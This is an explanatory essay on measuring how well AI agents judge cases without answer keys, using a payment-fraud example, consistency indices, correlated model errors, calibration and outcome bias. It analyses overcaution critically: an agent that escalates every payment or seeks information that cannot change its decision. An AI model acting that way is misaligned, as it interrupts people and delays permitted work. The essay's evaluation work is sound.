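An agent can avoid mistakes by escalating every decision, or avoid interrupting people by never asking. Suppose a company gives three agents the same 100 payments, of which 20 need a person's decision and 80 are routine. A wrong payment costs $10,000 and an interruption costs $100. An agent passes a case if it escalates a payment that needs a person's decision or handles a routine one alone.

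| Agent | Escalates, of the 20 that need it | Escalates, of the 80 routine | Pass rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 80% | $200,000 |
| Asks fairly often | 20 | 20 | 80% | $4,000 |
| Always asks | 20 | 80 | 20% | $10,000 |

The first two agents have the same pass rate, but one costs the company fifty times as much as the other. The agent that always asks has by far the lowest pass rate, yet it still costs the company much less than the one that never asks.

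The ranking of the agents changes with the costs. If every answer takes a day and each late payment costs another $3,000, the agent that always asks costs $310,000, which is worse than never asking. The agent in the middle now costs $124,000, and half of that comes from its 20 needless questions, which hardly mattered before.

Evaluators should therefore report separately how often an agent fails to escalate when it should and how often it escalates when it needn't. A company can then weight each type of error by its own costs. The mix of cases also matters. An agent that always asks will score misleadingly well on a test where most cases contain a planted problem, whereas in a real payment queue perhaps one invoice in a thousand is suspicious.

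The two rates describe an agent under only one set of conditions. An evaluator can rerun the same payments with one line of the instructions changed, so that the manager replies within a minute in one run and can't reply until the next day in the other. In the second run, a sensible agent would settle more of the small payments itself and ask only about those worth delaying for a day.

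## Checks that need no agreed answer

To count an agent's needless escalations, someone first has to decide which payments needed a person, and treasurers may disagree about that too. But an evaluator can find some faults without recruiting a panel. For example, an agent was wrong at least once if it put the chance of fraud for the same e-mail at 10 percent in one run and 70 percent in the next.

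### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

James Shanteau, the psychologist who listed the occupations in which experts perform well and badly, also worked on how to recognize an expert when nobody has the answers. In 2003 he and David Weiss proposed an index in *Empirical assessment of expertise*. They argued that an expert must at least tell different cases apart and treat the same case alike each time. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, combines the two:

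CWS = variation between ratings of different cases / variation between repeated ratings of the same case

Suppose two treasurers rate three e-mails for fraud risk from 0 to 10, and rate them again some weeks later.

| | E-mail 1 | E-mail 2 | E-mail 3 | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 36 |
| Ben | 1, 4 | 7, 4 | 7, 10 | 4 |

The two treasurers' ratings average 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5 for the three e-mails, and 5.5 overall. The squared differences from the overall average are 9, 0 and 9, which add up to 18. Multiplying that sum by the two ratings per e-mail and dividing by one less than the number of e-mails gives 18 × 2 / 2 = 18 for the top of the fraction.

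The denominator is half the squared difference between the two ratings of an e-mail, averaged over the e-mails. Ana's ratings always differ by 1, which gives 0.5, and Ben's by 3, which gives 4.5. Ana scores 18 / 0.5 = 36 and Ben 18 / 4.5 = 4. A treasurer who gave every e-mail a 5 the first time and a 6 the second would score 0, because her ratings don't separate the e-mails.

In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) tested the CWS index on tasks with known answers to see whether it tracks real skill. They ranked 20 students at mental arithmetic by CWS and by accuracy, and the two rankings correlated at 0.46. For 12 golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68, even though the index used only how far the ball rolled, not where the target was. Comparing each person with the group's average answer gave higher correlations, 0.70 for arithmetic and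 0.89 for putting. A panel is therefore still worth having for work that people do reasonably well.

The index has had mixed success with professionals. Weiss and colleagues cite a study of judgments about workers' risk of arm and shoulder disorders. Ergonomists scored higher than other professionals who regularly make such judgments, and scores rose with training but not with years of experience.

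Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly. The pilots were best at telling the scenarios apart, but the geography students were the most consistent. The researchers suspected that people were remembering their earlier ratings, so in a second study, with qualified pilots only, they added a task to interfere with memory. Scores in that study rose with flight experience.

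A rater can score well on the index by responding consistently to an irrelevant feature, a flaw that Weiss and colleagues acknowledge and that better procedure can't fix. Suppose a third treasurer, Cal, rates fraud risk by how badly an e-mail is written. The thief writes well and the real supplier writes in a hurry, so Cal gives the fraud a 2 and a 3 and the genuine e-mail an 8 and a 9. If he gives the e-mail in between a 5 and a 6, his CWS is 36, the same as Ana's. A high score therefore shows only that a rater is responding dependably to something, though a low score is still good evidence against the rater.

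### Repeating and rewording a case for a model

An AI agent that starts each run afresh can't remember its earlier rating, so it avoids the pilots' problem. But it may give almost the same answer each time it is given exactly the same text, which would bring the index's denominator close to zero and make the index very large. Evaluators should therefore reword the case as well as repeat it, and report the variation from each separately.

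Repetition is still useful for agents whose runs vary. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes average success from success on every run of a task. An agent with an 80 percent average might complete the same four tasks in five every time. Another might have an 80 percent chance on every task, so it would complete a given task five times in a row only 33 percent of the time. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second could fail at any task.

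*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores consistency on one task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, so evaluators should always report the success rate with this score.

A few runs aren't enough to identify the cases a model decides inconsistently. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) selected 65 requests that DeepSeek had approved in one, two or three of four runs. Over 34 further runs, only 24 of the 65 had approval rates between 25 and 75 percent. This is to be expected by chance, since a request that a model approves 90 percent of the time has a 34 percent chance of producing a mixed result in four runs.

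Rewording a case shows whether an agent reacts to things that shouldn't matter, but an agent that ignored the text would also pass. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how models handle complaints, therefore changed the facts as well as the writing style. The facts moved decisions more than the style did, so the small effect of style can't be explained by models ignoring the text. The study also found that rewriting complaints in one standard style narrowed the gaps between writers for GPT-4o-mini but reversed two of them for another system, Jev.

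For the supplier payment, an evaluator might make these changes one at a time:

| Change | What a sound agent does |
|---|---|
| The e-mail is blunter but gives the same facts | The same as before |
| Harlow comes last in the payment queue instead of first | The same as before |
| Harlow confirms the change on the number in its contract | Pays the new account |
| The manager's flight is cancelled | Asks the manager |
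| The amount falls from $200,000 to $2,000 | Treasurers may disagree |

Evaluators can use the first two rows without agreeing on the right action in the original case. But someone still has to decide which details are relevant, and the last row shows that experts can disagree about that too.

Agents can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, for the same reason as Cal. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer in all 12 responses on 25 of 30 items from legal documents, and four of those answers were wrong. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) describes seven models whose answers depended reliably on the item but did not match an independent standard.

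### Models and Polish disability assessors

Another way to test consistency is to ask for two judgments that should agree. Disability boards in Poland decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care from someone else. If they decide that the person does, the family can receive substantial support. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) put that question to 18 physicians and 17 psychologists, some of whom had never served on a board, and to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism or dyslexia, rated each person's functioning from 1 to 5, and then answered the question about care.

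The researchers altered two details that shouldn't matter. In some versions the person's difficulties came at the start of the description instead of being spread through it, and in others a photograph showed the person looking unhappy. Neither change significantly affected the experts or the models, though the researchers say the changes may have been too subtle.

They also expected lower ratings of functioning to go with more decisions to grant care, but found no significant link among either experts or models. They call this inconsistency, but I doubt the data show that. The samples were small, and the analysis seems to compare each assessor's total number of yes answers with that assessor's ratings. Even if each assessor granted care to exactly the people she rated lowest, there could be no link across assessors, because they might draw the line in different places. And a boy with severe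 dyslexia may function poorly at school without needing constant care.

The split between the professions is more informative. Physicians and psychologists rated functioning similarly, but over ten cases the psychologists granted care 5.35 times on average, the physicians 3.67 times and the models 3.57 times. In interviews, most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean things like eating, dressing and moving about. Most psychologists also included communication and relationships, which only two of the models mentioned, and only in a narrow sense. The models in effect applied the physicians' interpretation of the rule, and making them perfectly consistent would not show whether that interpretation is right.

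Wodziński and colleagues also gave the models and the experts a questionnaire about willingness to admit error. The models averaged 41 out of 45 and the experts 29, but these scores were not significantly linked to the decisions or the ratings. An agent's statement that it might be mistaken is poor evidence that it will notice its mistakes.

### Humanity's First Exam

For some uses, an agent has to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When a model had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, those five averaged 86 percent, ranging from 81 to 92.

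Each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. The exam doesn't measure professional judgment, because its questions have right answers, it allows no tools, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But it does show how unreliable a model with a high average score can be. If an agent handles each invoice correctly 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will process 39 invoices without a mistake only about 30 percent of the time.

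### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

When there is no answer key, agreement among several models is not a reliable sign that their answer is right. Even human experts can agree because they share an error, and models have more in common with one another than human experts do.

The extreme case is one model asked several times. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, each question in a medical exam set eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, or 59 percent of the set, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4 percent) were wrong. On a much harder set, 79.0 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. A larger model would make fewer mistakes, but the vote still couldn't show which of its unanimous answers were wrong.

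Wang and colleagues then looked for documents that contradicted each unanimous answer and asked the question again. Across three sets of questions, the majority abandoned wrong answers 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the time and right answers 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the time. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it documents changed none of the 746 answers. An evaluator should therefore challenge an agent with evidence instead of asking whether it is sure, although most of the wrong answers in this study did not change even when challenged with evidence.

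Different models are less alike than copies of the same model, but they still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so almost every time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so choosing the best models for a vote doesn't solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT and Claude models share confident errors, though on too few questions to be sure.

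*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can limit a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Part of that gap may come from including weak models in the vote. But a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors, would be right 95 percent of the time.

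Disagreement among models is more useful than unanimous agreement, which is only a weak reason not to ask a lawyer. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, so a split vote is a good reason to ask one.

### Whether choices respond to probabilities and stakes

A coherence test changes the odds or the stakes and checks whether the agent's choice changes as it should. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) recommends such tests for work like sorting insurance claims, where correct labels are expensive and often record only what one reviewer thought. The evaluator first has to state a standard for how the choice should change. A common standard is expected utility, under which a decision-maker weights the value of each possible consequence of an option by its probability and picks the option with the highest total.

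In the supplier case, the 20 percent threshold for holding the payment assumes a $200,000 payment and a $50,000 stoppage. If the stoppage costs $100,000, the threshold rises to 100/300, or 33 percent, because holding the payment has become more expensive. An evaluator can tell agents the chance of fraud, raise it in steps, and record where each one stops paying:

| Agent | Stops paying, $50,000 stoppage | Stops paying, $100,000 stoppage |
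|---|---|---|
| Minimizes average cost | 20% | 33% |
| Especially dislikes paying thieves | 5% | 9.5% |
| Ignores the stoppage | 20% | 20% |

The second agent passes because both its thresholds fit a single preference. It behaves as if losing a dollar to a thief were 4.75 times as bad as losing a dollar to a stoppage. A coherence test can't show whether the company shares that preference. The third agent fails because no such preference fits its choices, and an agent that pays at 10 percent, holds at 15 and pays again at 25 fails for the same reason. The evaluator can also ask the agent separately for the chance that the e-mail is a fraud and the chance that it is genuine, and check that the two add up to 100 percent.

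Other coherence tests check whether someone seeks information that could change the decision. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses a problem about a patient who has an 80 percent chance of an invented disease, globoma, and otherwise has one of two others. The doctor will treat the likeliest disease. A scan is always positive for the second disease, always negative for the third, and equally likely to be positive or negative for globoma. Many people want the scan, but it can't change the treatment. Even if the second disease had the entire other 20 percent, a positive result would leave globoma at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67 percent, still the likeliest disease. An agent makes the same mistake if it telephones three people about a payment it will hold whatever they say.

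Mellers and colleagues gave such problems to "superforecasters", the most accurate 2 percent of entrants in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The superforecasters matched or beat both less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on consistency, telling cases apart and coherence. This suggests that the checks are related to accuracy. But superforecasters also scored higher than average forecasters on intelligence tests, and intelligence could explain both their accuracy and their performance on the checks. Mellers and colleagues also note that most earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and accuracy. An agent can be coherent but inaccurate if it reasons correctly from a badly wrong probability.

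### Calibration and forecasting

Reality eventually grades some probabilities. An agent is well calibrated if, among all the e-mails to which it gives a 20 percent chance of fraud, about one in five turns out to be a fraud. The Brier score measures calibration together with the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose two of ten e-mails are frauds:

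| Agent | Probability for the 2 frauds | Probability for the 8 genuine | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates them | 70% | 10% | 0.026 |
| Gives the average | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Trusts everyone | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Always undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The first agent's score is (2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.026. The second agent is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which payment to hold. The Brier score reflects this, but a check of calibration alone would not. An agent also can't expect to improve its score by exaggerating, because reporting the probability it really believes gives it the best expected score.

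Forecasting tournaments apply this score to questions that nobody can answer yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty. Using a straight-line trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. If that projection was right, models and superforecasters are now about equal.

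A good forecasting record would show that an agent's probabilities are informative, but not that the agent acts well on them or that its skill at questions about elections and wars extends to questions about suppliers' e-mails.

### Judging decisions by their results

Outcomes can be used to grade forecasts, but they are a poor way to grade a single decision. People use them anyway, even when they know better, which psychologists call outcome bias. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five experiments in which students evaluated other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. Students rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the outcome was good, although they knew everything the decision-maker had known. Those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count.

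An evaluator who knows the outcome before grading an agent's log is open to the same bias, so graders should see the log with the ending removed. Historical labels can carry the bias too. Helzner points out that a file may mark an insurance claim as correctly handled only because nothing went wrong later.

Suppose one agent makes a payment that has a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent, and another makes one that has a 40 percent chance. If agents should pay only when the chance is below 20 percent, the first agent is right to pay and the second is reckless. But the first payment could still turn out to be fraudulent, and the second has a 60 percent chance of being legitimate, so grading each agent by the result of one payment could put the reckless agent ahead.

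Results become informative over many cases, because luck averages out. To tell two success rates apart with the usual settings (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), the number of cases per agent is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 90 and 80 percent, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 cases for each agent. The cases have to be different, because running one e-mail 200 times shows only how the agent handles that e-mail.

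Measuring rare disasters takes far more cases. Distinguishing an agent that pays a thief twice in 1,000 payments from one that does so once takes about 23,500 payments per agent. If an agent makes no such mistake in *n* cases, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without a mistake. Hardly any evaluators can run that many. Instead, they write cases in which a disaster is much more likely than in ordinary work, and then have to estimate how often such cases come up.
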